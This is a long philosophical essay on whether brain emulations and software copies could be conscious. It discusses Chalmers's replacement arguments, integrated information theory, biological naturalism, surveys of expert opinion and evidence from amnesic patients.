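Even if the fading argument works, the silicon duplicate might still see blue where the original sees red. The systems in between could see shades of purple without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was, so Chalmers adds a second thought experiment.

Suppose the person sees red and the duplicate sees blue, with a series of systems between them in which chips have replaced 10%, 20%, 30% of the brain and so on. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these ten steps must change the experience enough for a person to notice. The chips that make the difference at that step could be installed beside the neurons they duplicate, with a switch that determines which circuit controls the rest of the brain. Each time the switch is flipped, the apple on the desk would go from looking red to looking blue, or back again. But both circuits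 send out the same signals, so the person would carry on as if nothing had happened and couldn't even be startled.

Chalmers calls this dancing qualia. In 1995 he found it much harder to believe than fading qualia, because the change is striking and immediate and the person is paying full attention. Mogensen notes that Chalmers has since come to consider the fading argument stronger. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue that the switch argument equivocates by relying on an expression with two senses.

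Chalmers admits that a shift from dark red to a very slightly darker red could happen in steps too small to notice. He also admits that the switch can't test whether experience depends on a system's history or on its speed, since a circuit that ran much faster or slower than the neurons around it would not work with them. He considers these possibilities coherent but arbitrary.

Chalmers expects that the subject of the experiment would report a constant red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the design of the circuits guarantees the report, as it does in Schneider's chip test.

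### From a brain full of chips to a program

Chips in a skull are separate physical parts, each connected to its neighbours, whereas a software copy would probably run on a general-purpose computer, where one processor does the work of a great many neurons. *Mind Uploading*, which Chalmers took from his 2010 essay, extends his argument to uploading. It describes nanotransfer, in which tiny robots replace neurons one by one. Extending the argument from nanotransfer to a program made from a scan takes several steps.

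1. A robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it and takes its place.
2. The robot sends the calculations by radio to a computer outside the head and passes the results on to the neighbouring cells.
3. As neighbouring neurons move to the computer, they exchange signals there, until no living neurons remain.
4. One processor updates many simulated neurons in turn and stores the state of each until it is needed again.
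5. An artificial or virtual body takes over from the living one.
6. Engineers make the same program directly from a scan, without any gradual replacement.

The sequence depends on Chalmers's stated assumption that a computer can calculate what a neuron does. If some process in the brain were impossible to compute, no program could be a functional isomorph of the brain.

The shared processor is the most disputed step. Chalmers defended something similar in 1995. He imagined tiny people replacing the neurons, then fewer people each doing the work of several neurons and keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. If the original causal pattern survives among the marks on paper, he accepts that the system has experiences, although the person keeping the records need not share them. Defenders of IIT deny that a conventional computer preserves the pattern that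 matters.

Sharing a processor also tends to slow a simulation down. The Fudan simulation ran about 120 times slower than a brain. Chalmers would compare a slow copy with an equally slowed version of the original, but this leaves open whether the slowing itself affects experience.

A program built from a scan has a different history from one that gradually replaced a living brain. That difference could affect experience only if the past acted on the present without leaving any trace in the system's current structure. Chalmers reasonably finds this implausible.

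He also predicts that most people would stop doubting once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved normally. He may well be right, but these people would behave normally even if their experience had faded.

### A nation in place of a brain

In 1978, Block objected to functionalism by imagining the people of China each doing the job of a neuron, using two-way radios to signal to one another and to an artificial body. If they followed the right rules, they would reproduce the brain's functional organisation. Block thought it absurd that the nation as a whole would then have experiences of its own. Searle made the same point about water pipes and wind machines.

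Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion nerve cells to produce experience, yet they do. Our sense of what is bizarre is therefore a poor guide to what can be conscious. This weakens Block's objection but gives no reason to think that the nation is conscious.

The replacement argument is supposed to provide that reason. In this version, people with radios, rather than chips, replace a man's neurons one at a time, each receiving and sending the right signals. Anyone who denies that the final crowd is conscious must again say whether the man's experience stopped suddenly or faded during the replacement.

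In practice, no nation could act out a brain neuron by neuron. China has about 1.4 billion people, so each person would have to stand in for about 60 neurons, and people with radios respond far more slowly than nerve cells. A functionalist can therefore deny that any real population would have a brain's organisation, but that doesn't answer Block's question about an imaginary population that did.

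### Vague boundaries and whole experiences

Mogensen offers a way to deny that the silicon duplicate is conscious without accepting that experience suddenly vanishes or that Joe is wrong about his own mind. He starts from the biological view that an experience is a pattern of activity across a living brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as brain activity, because no exact number of neurons separates a brain from something else.

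He compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a statue of someone else. In the same way, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe is having the original, vivid experience of the game, but he definitely isn't having a different one, such as seeing dull pink. If so, it isn't definitely true that Joe is conscious, so he isn't a conscious person who misjudges his experience.

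On many accounts of vagueness, borderline statements are neither true nor false. If so, nobody could truly say of any particular neuron that the experience was there before its replacement and gone afterwards. Some of these accounts allow degrees of truth. Suppose that people could reasonably set the minimum share of living neurons for a brain anywhere from 40% to 60%. A system with 55% living neurons would count as a brain under three quarters of the possible minimums, and one with 45% under only a quarter. As Joe's neurons were replaced, the statement that he has the original experience would gradually become less true, without the colours he experiences becoming any duller.

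Other philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, a single neuron would make the difference between a vivid experience and none. Mogensen thinks this is less odd than it sounds. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might wear away while its content stays the same to the end.

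Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen answers that it is also hard to believe consciousness had a sharp beginning, since animals evolved gradually from single cells. He adds that anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity should expect its boundaries to be as vague as the brain's.

He also needs a stronger assumption. Suppose surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information and leave the rest alone. The living neurons would presumably still support hearing and smell, so Joe would have those experiences but no visual ones. Joe would still insist that he could see, and Chalmers's problem would return.

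To avoid this, Mogensen assumes a form of holism, on which the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Joe's hearing then depends on whether the entire pattern, including the activity in the chips, still counts as brain activity. The same view doesn't imply that people who are blind from brain damage lose their other senses. In their case, the pattern contains no visual information, and living cells carry the whole pattern.

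In a working paper with the same title, Mogensen (2024) called his reliance on this assumption the "greatest weakness" of the reply and said he went back and forth on whether it was believable. In the published version, he calls the assumption plausible but controversial.

Chalmers can't easily exploit the weakness, because he accepts a form of holism himself. Some of holism's opponents can't easily exploit it either, because they think local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself, even when the person can't report it. If so, healthy people can have experiences they are unable to judge, which undermines Chalmers's case against fading. Mogensen allows that someone might reject holism on other grounds and keep Chalmers's argument. His reply gives biological theorists a consistent way to resist Chalmers, but no independent reason to think the silicon duplicate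 lacks experience.

### Could anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

Chalmers's thought experiments all require a substitute that performs all of a neuron's relevant functions. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything very different from a neuron could perform them all. Besides firing, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the tissue, and to ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They also change their own future responses. Cells called astrocytes regulate the synapses, and in fruit flies they directly influence some behaviour. Cao argues that because the brain's signalling is so closely tied to its metabolism, only a narrow range of things could carry out the brain's functions.

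Cao points out that this is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which concerns only systems that share an organisation. Chalmers likewise says that if silicon can't do what a neuron does, a silicon brain is not a functional isomorph and cannot be a counterexample. So the principle might be true and still never apply to a chip. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) lists Cao among several philosophers who question how often physically different systems share mental states.

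The difficulty is greatest for the half-replaced brains in the middle of the series. A chip surrounded by living cells would have to release and absorb real chemicals, whereas a complete emulation could represent their effects as numbers, though that may take enormous computing power. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a lot of computation, and simulating a whole brain in that much detail might be physically impossible in the time and space available. How much this matters depends on how much molecular detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. Even if half-replaced brains turned out to be impossible, Chalmers would think it arbitrary for his principle to hold only between systems that allow gradual replacement.

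Pigliucci's *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014) replies directly to Chalmers. Pigliucci stresses that neurons have to grow, form synapses and respond to chemical signals, and that many materials could not do this. Whether silicon could is a question for experiment. John Danaher's commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which sets out Pigliucci's objections, summarises this one as an argument that a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to build a functional isomorph, which we don't. That argument fails, because not knowing how to build something doesn't make it impossible. The objection does, however, give a reason to doubt that any particular upload is an isomorph.

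Pigliucci also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar. Chalmers accepts that some properties don't carry over to a simulation. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, for example, but a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness carries over too, because of the replacement argument.

### What the argument leaves open for real copies

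If Chalmers is right, any fine-grained functional duplicate of a conscious person is conscious. A law of nature might link experience to functional organisation, and he thinks even a dualist could accept such a law. He doesn't claim to have shown that experience is nothing more than this organisation, or which features of the organisation produce it.

An actual emulation would probably only approximate the original brain, as the Berkeley fly model does by using uniform neurons. Chalmers requires a match detailed enough to determine all of a system's behaviour, but he does not say how much error experience could survive. An emulation that usually behaved like the original might fall just short of that requirement, and we could not tell from his principle alone whether it was conscious.

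His reasoning partly extends to coarser copies. Suppose a device replaces a whole visual area and sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, but works differently inside. The person would still form the same judgements in the same way, so it would again be odd if their visual experience had disappeared. This reason weakens as the device grows to include the areas that form judgements, because the person may then say the right words without making anything like the original judgements. A functional reconstruction of a whole person replaces those areas too, so the argument gives little reason to think it would be conscious.

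Memory also affects which copies count as duplicates. A reset copy can be an exact functional duplicate of a healthy person for as long as it runs, but a non-recording copy can't, because the next day the copy and the person would give different answers about what had happened. A non-recording copy should instead be compared with a person who can't form lasting memories. If that person has experiences, the principle implies that a copy with the same organisation has them too.

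## Is a simulated brain only a description of a brain?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet and that a simulated fire burns nothing down. He saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to be different. A weather program holds numbers that stand for pressure, temperature and wind. A whole brain emulation would hold numbers that stand for voltages and synapses, so on Searle's view it would describe a brain in great detail without doing what a brain does.

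Chalmers's reply, that a simulated computer really is a computer, shows that some things survive simulation. If a simulated pocket calculator shows 12 for 7 + 5, the answer is as good as a real calculator's. Calculating is handling information, which a simulation also does, whereas rain is made of water. So the objection works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like calculating, and comparing it to a storm can't show that it is.

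In later work, Searle responded to the calculator example by arguing that a physical process counts as calculation only when someone interprets it that way. In a calculator, currents flow through a circuit, and people read the shapes on the display as numbers. But a person's toothache hurts whether or not anyone interprets their brain activity. If computation depends on an observer and experience does not, running the right computation can't be enough to produce experience.

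### Simulating, implementing and realising

Kanai and Ma wrote their June 2026 paper to answer this objection. They accept much of it, agreeing that a mere description of a brain is not conscious. They then try to define a kind of computation that a physical system carries out whether or not anybody interprets it. This requires separating four relations that people often confuse.

- *External simulation.* A system M simulates a brain B when an observer reads M's states as standing for B's states. This depends on the observer's choices, as with the weather program.
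- *Implementation.* M implements a computation C when M's physical states correspond to C's states and change in step with them. The match must hold for every input that C covers, not just for one run.
- *Intrinsic realisation.* M implements C, and the states in the match are M's own. Each one makes a real difference to how M behaves and how it responds to a disturbance.
- *Duplication.* M also reproduces B's physical make-up.

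The second and third definitions are meant to block an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A rock passes through a vast number of physical states, and someone could label them so that they spell out the steps of any program. If that were enough to run a program, every rock would be running every mind. But the labels fit only the states that actually occurred. If the program had received a different input, it would have gone through different steps, while the rock would have carried on as before. A more complex labelling might handle many inputs and so count as an implementation, but it would not be a realisation if the divisions between states came from the labelling and made no difference to the rock.

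Kanai and Ma illustrate realisation with a system that has two stored values, x and y, each 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, reports x and updates itself by the rule

x_{t+1} = y_t,  y_{t+1} = x_t ⊕ u_t

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. Suppose that x starts at 0 and y at 1, and the inputs are 1 and then 0. The reports are 0, 1, 1. A chip with one memory cell for x and another for y will produce this sequence, and so will a recording that simply plays it back. Now let an experimenter set y to 0 after the first step. The chip reports 0, 1, 0, as the rule requires. The recording has no y to set, so it plays 0, 1, 1 again. The chip realises the structure, even though it is made of silicon and runs to a clock, and the recording does not.

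To compare a machine with a whole brain, Kanai and Ma require a one-to-one pairing between the two systems' states, inputs, interventions and measurements. If h pairs each brain state s with a machine state, and Δ is the rule that gives the next state, then

h(Δ_B(s)) = Δ_M(h(s)).

The result must be the same whether we let the brain take a step and then look up the matching machine state, or look up the matching state first and then let the machine take a step. This must hold under every relevant input and intervention, and the effects we would measure inside the two systems must also match. If a brain's organisation includes its body or surroundings, the machine needs counterparts for those too. A film of a brain and a wiring map stored on a disk both fail this test. Kanai and Ma say that a conventional computer running an emulation may or may not pass.

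Their main result is that if a property Q of conscious beings depends only on this kind of organisation, and a machine M realises the organisation of a brain B, then Q(M) = Q(B). They point out that this follows almost at once from the definitions. The controversial parts are the assumption that consciousness depends on organisation and the choice of what counts as the same organisation.

They also consider imperfect copies, which Chalmers's principle left unsettled. Suppose that a difference d in organisation never changes experience by more than L × d, for some fixed number L. Then a copy whose organisation differs from the original's by less than ε will differ in experience by less than Lε. This is reassuring only if the assumption is true, and the assumption would be false if experience stopped abruptly at some threshold. Nobody knows what L is, or how to measure either kind of difference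 in a person.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a further difficulty by asking how idle machinery could affect what a system experiences now, merely because it would have responded to some other input. Kanai and Ma reply that idle machinery doesn't count. In the two-cell chip, the cell that would respond to a disturbance is the one the chip reads and rewrites at every step, so what the chip would have done otherwise depends on parts that are already active.

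Kanai and Ma don't claim that consciousness is computational, that any existing computer meets their standard, or that a copy would be the same person as the original. They also admit that their definition doesn't specify the scale at which to describe a system. One could describe a computer running an emulation as billions of transistors switching or as simulated neurons exchanging signals, and it might match the brain only under the second description. They conclude that a critic must name the organisation that a simulation lacks and explain why consciousness needs it. That demand is fair, but anyone who says that a particular emulation is conscious must likewise explain why its organisation is enough.

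### Integrated information and the stored-program computer

Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) do name something that is missing. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features they think every experience has, such as being specific and forming a single whole. Seeing a black draughts piece rules out seeing a white one, which in the simplest case amounts to one bit of information. Seeing a face involves eyes, a nose and a mouth in particular positions, but the person sees one face. Tononi and Koch then ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for these features.

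Their answer concerns the power of a system's parts to affect one another. Roughly, the calculation goes like this.

1. Take a set of parts in its present state and work out how far that state narrows down what the set did just before and what it will do next.
2. Cut the set in two at its weakest point, so that the pieces no longer affect each other, and repeat the calculation.
3. The difference is the set's integrated information. If the cut changes nothing, the set is only a collection of separate things.
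4. Compare all the overlapping sets. The one with the most integrated information is a "complex", and only complexes are conscious.
5. Add up the causes and effects that the complex's parts specify, alone and in combination. The total, written Φ, gives the amount of consciousness, and the way these causes and effects fit together gives its character.

Two lamps wired together illustrate the idea of a cut. If each lamp copies the other, cutting the wires destroys the pattern, so the pair is integrated. The cut makes no difference if each lamp's next state depends only on its own last state.

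The theory accounts neatly for why people can lose the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and remain conscious, even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex. IIT's defenders attribute this to the cerebellum's wiring, which consists largely of separate modules that hardly affect one another.

On this theory, doing the same thing does not mean feeling the same thing. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, gives the example of a person and a camera that both fix on a dot. The paper points out that the person also sees a space extending around the dot, whereas the camera could do its job with nothing inside it that would account for such a space. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* measures the difference in the coin-counting systems described earlier. Two of them have the same integration, 2 units, but one has a Φ of only 3.64, far lower than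 the other's.

Under IIT, a software copy of a brain fails to be conscious because of the hardware it runs on. A neuron in a brain acts physically on thousands of others, but simulated neurons in a conventional computer are only stored values that a shared processor updates in turn. The computer's physical parts are transistors, each of which directly affects only a few others, and their connections stay the same whether the computer is running a brain emulation or a spreadsheet. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections to digital minds, stresses that causal power in IIT belongs to these physical connections and not to the software running on them. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) concludes that, on this theory, even a flawless simulation of a human brain would not make the computer conscious.

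Findlay and colleagues (2024) checked this on systems small enough to analyse. They compared a simple integrated network of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as ordinary computers do. The computer reproduced the network's function completely. But when they applied IIT's calculations to both, the two cause-effect structures diverged fundamentally, according to co-author Albantakis. So by IIT's standards, the computer would not have the experience, however slight, of the network it simulates. This result shows what IIT implies, but it isn't evidence that IIT is true, because nobody can check whether either system feels anything.

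Under IIT, whether a simulated brain is conscious could depend on the hardware running it. The theory does not require living tissue, and Schwitzgebel notes that, if it is right, engineers could easily design AI systems with as much consciousness as they liked. A neuromorphic chip, which imitates the layout of a nervous system, might qualify if every neuron had its own circuit and the circuits acted directly on one another. In many existing neuromorphic chips, one circuit takes turns simulating many neurons, so being neuromorphic is not enough. In the sequence of steps that Chalmers uses to get from a brain to a program, IIT therefore implies that consciousness would be lost when the neurons came to share a processor. A skull full of suitably connected chips might be conscious even if the same network running on a server was not.

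Findlay and colleagues treat the computer's hardware elements as its parts. Kanai and Ma's best reply is that this choice is imposed from outside the system, since a combination of elements might capture the system's own organisation better. If simulated neurons are real causes at their own scale, a brain-like structure might exist at that scale too. IIT excludes such overlaps because it allows consciousness only at the scale where integration is greatest. Kanai and Ma say that the possibility of conscious simulations depends on this rule, though they don't claim the rule is wrong. It is a postulate that no experiment has tested separately from the rest of the theory.

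A second difficulty is that the theory implies a regular grid of very simple switches, wired in the right way and doing nothing useful, could be more conscious than a person, while a perfect emulation of that person felt nothing. Supporters accept such consequences, but anyone who judges theories partly by what they imply about particular cases has a reason to doubt that experience needs the cause-effect structure the emulation lacks.

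### The case from living things

Other critics think a simulated brain would not be conscious because it would not be alive. Philosophers call this view biological naturalism, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) makes one of the fullest cases for it.

Seth begins with the division between software and hardware. Engineers can move a program between computers because it doesn't depend on which machine runs it. A brain has no such separate program, he argues, because its neurons keep changing their own chemistry and connections as they work.

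Seth then ties experience to keeping the body alive. According to predictive processing, a theory he helped develop, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. He thinks the most basic predictions concern the body itself, such as its temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry, and help keep these within limits the animal can survive. In his view, moods and emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. Self-maintenance continues down to single cells, which must rebuild their own membranes and proteins or die, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Seth finds no level below which this activity only keeps the body alive and plays no part in the mind.

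Living cells also depend on time in a way that algorithms don't. An algorithm gives the same answer whether a microsecond or a century passes between two steps, but a living cell starts to break down as soon as its metabolism stops.

An emulation could represent all of this, including a falling glucose level and a failing membrane. But the computer doesn't lose power when the simulated glucose runs out, and it keeps working if the simulated cell dies. A biological naturalist would say this is why the rainstorm is the right comparison. Seth doesn't present his case as a proof, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines come to resemble brains or living things more closely.

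Schwitzgebel grants that autopoiesis is an attractive candidate, because it gives a creature a boundary between itself and everything else and means that things can go well or badly for it. But he finds no developed explanation of why something that does not produce itself couldn't also be conscious. He also describes a solar-powered robot that would meet a minimal standard for autopoiesis. It looks for energy, orders and fits its own spare parts, and detects cracks in its shell by the light that comes through. The robot would lack a cell's chemical self-renewal, but an emulation on a rented server would lack even the robot's stake in its own upkeep. Schwitzgebel's example therefore supports the possibility of consciousness in robots more than in software copies.

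Schwitzgebel's other reply is that consciousness probably doesn't require neurons quite like ours. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be surprising if the only conscious beings in it lived on Earth or if all the others shared our cell biology in detail. He concedes that consciousness might still require some feature that all living things share and computer chips lack.

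Life support raises a slightly stronger objection to Seth's view. Patients can stay awake and feel pain while ventilators or dialysis machines take over parts of their bodies' self-regulation. A defender can reply that the patients' neurons are still metabolising, but biological naturalists have not yet identified what metabolism adds to experience beyond keeping neurons able to signal.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further, arguing that experience is fundamental, that only self-maintaining life can be a subject of it, and that a machine is at best a mimic. But they use "experience" both in the ordinary sense, for what it is like to see red or feel pain, and for the process of living through something, which they say continues in dreamless sleep. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthesia has an experience in this second sense, though she feels nothing. A software copy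 might well lack experience of the second kind, but that doesn't show that it would feel nothing. Bekkers and Ciaunica reply that if a machine could feel without living, its feeling would be so unlike ours that we should call it something other than consciousness. But using a different word doesn't settle whether the copy can suffer.

### How influence flows through a machine

In 2024, the philosopher Wanja Wiese reached a similar conclusion about computers from much weaker assumptions. He assumes for the sake of argument that the right neural computation is enough for consciousness, and asks whether any simulation of that computation would be conscious or whether the computer must carry it out in the right way.

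Wiese starts from the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. To keep existing, an organism has to stay within a small range of states, as a fish has to stay in water. Friston showed that one can describe such a system as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory signals and minimizing free energy, a measure of how badly its expectations fit those signals. In an organism, the internal states that correspond to these inferences act on one another directly, whereas in a conventional computer they do so only through the processor. Wiese argues that this difference in causal flow can distinguish systems that merely simulate consciousness from systems that replicate it. He leaves open the possibility that other hardware could have the right causal flow.

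The obvious reply is that simulated neurons still influence each other, even if they do so through a processor. If someone changes the stored value for one simulated neuron, its neighbours will respond at the next update. The memory cells in Kanai and Ma's chip also affect each other through clocked update circuits, and Kanai and Ma count that as realisation. In brains, too, one neuron influences another through several intermediate steps at a synapse. Wiese needs a reason why going through a processor should remove experience, and the free energy principle, which applies to bacteria as well as to people, doesn't obviously provide one.

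Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay based on a February 2026 talk in Vienna, makes a more sweeping criticism. It argues that believers in uploading mistake a map for the territory, an error the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. Uploading a mind requires separating it from its body, and therefore treating it as a pattern of rules. But scientists arrive at such patterns by leaving things out of a continuous tangle of chemical, electrical and mechanical processes. The essay contrasts a brain with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. A ship is a machine with a fixed number of separable parts and a definite function, so a new plank does everything the old one did.

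The charge is fair against anyone who thinks that a stored connectome is a mind. A running emulation is different, because it is a physical process in which one event causes another. Abstraction is also harmless when the thing being reproduced is a pattern. A tune played on a piano instead of a violin is still the same tune. The two sides dispute whether a mind is like a tune in this respect, so the essay can't settle the matter by calling abstraction a fallacy. The essay also dismisses computationalism as impossible to test by experiment, but the same objection applies to the claim that minds can't be separated from bodies.

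### Mandelbaum's doubts and Hanson's answer

In *Everything and More*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum uses the biological worries to challenge the hope that engineers could recreate a mind from its wiring diagram without understanding how brains work. He argues that whether they can depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Global workspace theory and higher-order theory, on which a state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it, both favour the plan because they describe functions that many kinds of hardware could perform. The third theory is a biological one associated with Ned Block, on which consciousness comes from the exchange of electrical and chemical signals in neurons like ours.

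Block's main evidence comes from experiments in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows of four. They can name only three or four letters in all, but if they are cued after the glimpse to report one row, they can name three or four letters from whichever row it is. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve, so experience contains more than people can access. If he is right, the experiments count against theories that define consciousness by access. They would not by themselves show that consciousness depends on biology, because recurrent processing theory also allows experience without access. It explains the experience by signals looping through the visual system, which a program might reproduce.

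Mandelbaum's second argument, which doesn't depend on Block, is that a functionalist has to look below the level of neurons for the states that matter. Serotonin, dopamine and other chemicals can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, without changing any connections. In the worm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing their wiring. Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. If the biological theory is true, the copy won't be conscious. If the relevant functions are at the molecular level, emulation may still be possible, but it will take far more data and knowledge than its supporters expect, and perhaps more computing power than anyone could supply.

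He adds that an upload without experience might not be useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads that feel nothing may have no desires, and on many theories a creature without desires has no beliefs either. They would then be "giant calculators" that their makers could not understand or motivate.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a future society of emulated people, replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He agrees that nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious and says that people in the field have long known this. He also agrees that more detail means more work, and notes that every discussion of emulation he has seen allows for structure inside the neurons. He rejects only the last claim. He argues that an emulation, by definition, gives the same outputs as the original brain for the same inputs.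 Employers could therefore train, pay and supervise it as they would the person, and they wouldn't need to know whether its motives were real, just as they don't with their current staff.

A reader who had studied with Mandelbaum objected in the comments that Hanson had misread the argument, because Mandelbaum is talking about a copy made from the connectome alone and expects it to behave differently from the original. Mandelbaum asks, for example, whether a sluggish copy of a very energetic woman would still be her. The reader seems to be right, so Hanson and Mandelbaum are largely discussing different machines. Mandelbaum's evidence is strong against a copy that contains only wiring. But emulation in the full sense includes the chemicals if they matter, as Asimov Press' list of requirements does, and the evidence about serotonin and dopamine shows only that this kind of copy is harder to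 make. The possibility that it would feel nothing then rests on the biological theory, which Mandelbaum calls very much alive but doesn't claim is true.

### How opinion divides

Surveys show that many people who work on these questions think a simulated brain could be conscious, but the samples are small or far from neutral. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The 2020 PhilPapers survey polled professional philosophers. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) received answers from 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope of later revival.

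| Source of the figures | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Caviola and Saad | How likely is it that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle? | median 90%, mean 86.4% |
| Caviola and Saad | How likely is it that some brain simulations could, in principle, have subjective experiences? | median 88%, mean 81.3% |
| PhilPapers 2020 | Is mind uploading, with a digital emulation replacing the brain, survival or death? | death about 54%, survival about 27% |
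| PhilPapers 2020, as McKenzie and colleagues report it | Is going through a teletransporter survival or death? | death 40.1%, survival 35.2% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Would an optimal whole brain emulation be revival for you, with continuity of experience? | yes or leaning yes 16, no or leaning no 5, unsure 1 |

The first two rows address consciousness directly. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. Respondents rated brain simulations above machine-learning systems, which had a median of 70%. But when asked what the first digital mind would be, they gave brain simulations a median of only 15%, mostly because they expected emulation to arrive late or never.

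The PhilPapers questions are about survival, so a philosopher could expect an upload to be conscious and still answer "death". Still, fewer philosophers expected to survive uploading, which leaves only software, than teletransportation, which builds a new living body. Some of them may have doubted that software could feel anything. In the same survey, according to Caviola and Saad, 36% of the philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, the largest group but well short of a majority.

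McKenzie and colleagues' question combines both issues, since a copy that has no experience can hardly give a person continuity of experience. On average, their respondents put the chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025 at 62%. The respondents have obvious reasons to be hopeful, however, and more than half of the 46 people invited did not reply. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation would keep the original person's views about emulation, so a sceptic's emulation would be unhappy to learn what it was running on.

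## Can there be experience without lasting memory?

If Chalmers's principle is right, a copy that stores no new memories has experiences whenever a person with the same organisation would. Nobody is organised exactly like such a copy, but people who can't form lasting memories come close. Brain damage has left a few people in this state, and anaesthetics can put anyone in it for an hour or two. Biological naturalists won't accept these people as evidence about software, but their cases can still show whether missing memory would be a further reason to doubt that a copy feels anything.

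### H.M., K.C. and Clive Wearing

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to stop the seizures of a 27-year-old man, known as H.M., by removing tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes. Scoville and Milner (1957) estimated that the operation had destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side. The brain needs this structure to form lasting memories of events. H.M. remained intelligent and could hold a conversation, but he forgot new events within minutes. He could still talk about his early life, although later tests suggested that he remembered few specific events from it. Of the three patients, he most closely resembles a non-recording copy.

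K.C., a Canadian, had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and damaged several other brain regions. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of amnesic patients' relationships, he could no longer relive events from any part of his life. He kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, and his language, intelligence and working memory were intact.

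Clive Wearing, a British musician, lost his memory when a herpes virus inflamed his brain. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes his episodic memory as entirely gone and his semantic memory as largely unaffected.

K.C. and Wearing are closer to the past-less copy, although K.C. still knew a good deal about himself. He knew that he had visited New Orleans in college and that his brother had died, just as most people know their date of birth without remembering the day. A past-less copy could have such knowledge too, and one without it would be worse off than any of these three men.

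The match is also imperfect because an amnesic brain still learns. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède, who hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as they shook hands. Later she was reluctant to take his hand, though she did not recall being pricked. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, notes that they can learn the emotional value of experiences and use it to make decisions. An emulation whose connections could not change at all would learn nothing in this way.

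### Feelings that outlast their cause

Hardly anyone doubts that these patients were conscious, since they could say what they saw and how they felt. At the University of Iowa, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) tested whether a feeling can continue after a person has forgotten what caused it. *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* describes their study of people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Most accounts report five patients, though NEJM Clinician reports four.

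The patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. The clips included the funeral in *Steel Magnolias* and practical jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. Five to ten minutes after the clips, the researchers used questions and pictures to test what the patients remembered. The patients rated their current feelings before the clips, straight after them, after the memory test, and 20 to 30 minutes after the clips.

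Healthy people recalled about 30 details from the films, according to Medical Xpress (2010). National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the five healthy participants remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients. One patient cried for several minutes at the sad clips and afterwards could not recall anything about them, but she was still sad well over half an hour later. All the patients' emotions outlasted their memory of the films. Their sadness lasted longer than the healthy group's, and their happiness lasted about as long.

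The patients rated how they felt at that moment, so they did not have to remember anything to answer. Feinstein suggests that their sadness persisted because they could not work out its source and so could not deal with it. Another patient similarly said in an interview that when she felt really sad, she had to find out why. The psychologist Merel Kindt told National Geographic that the team could easily have tested this idea by giving people a reason for their sadness.

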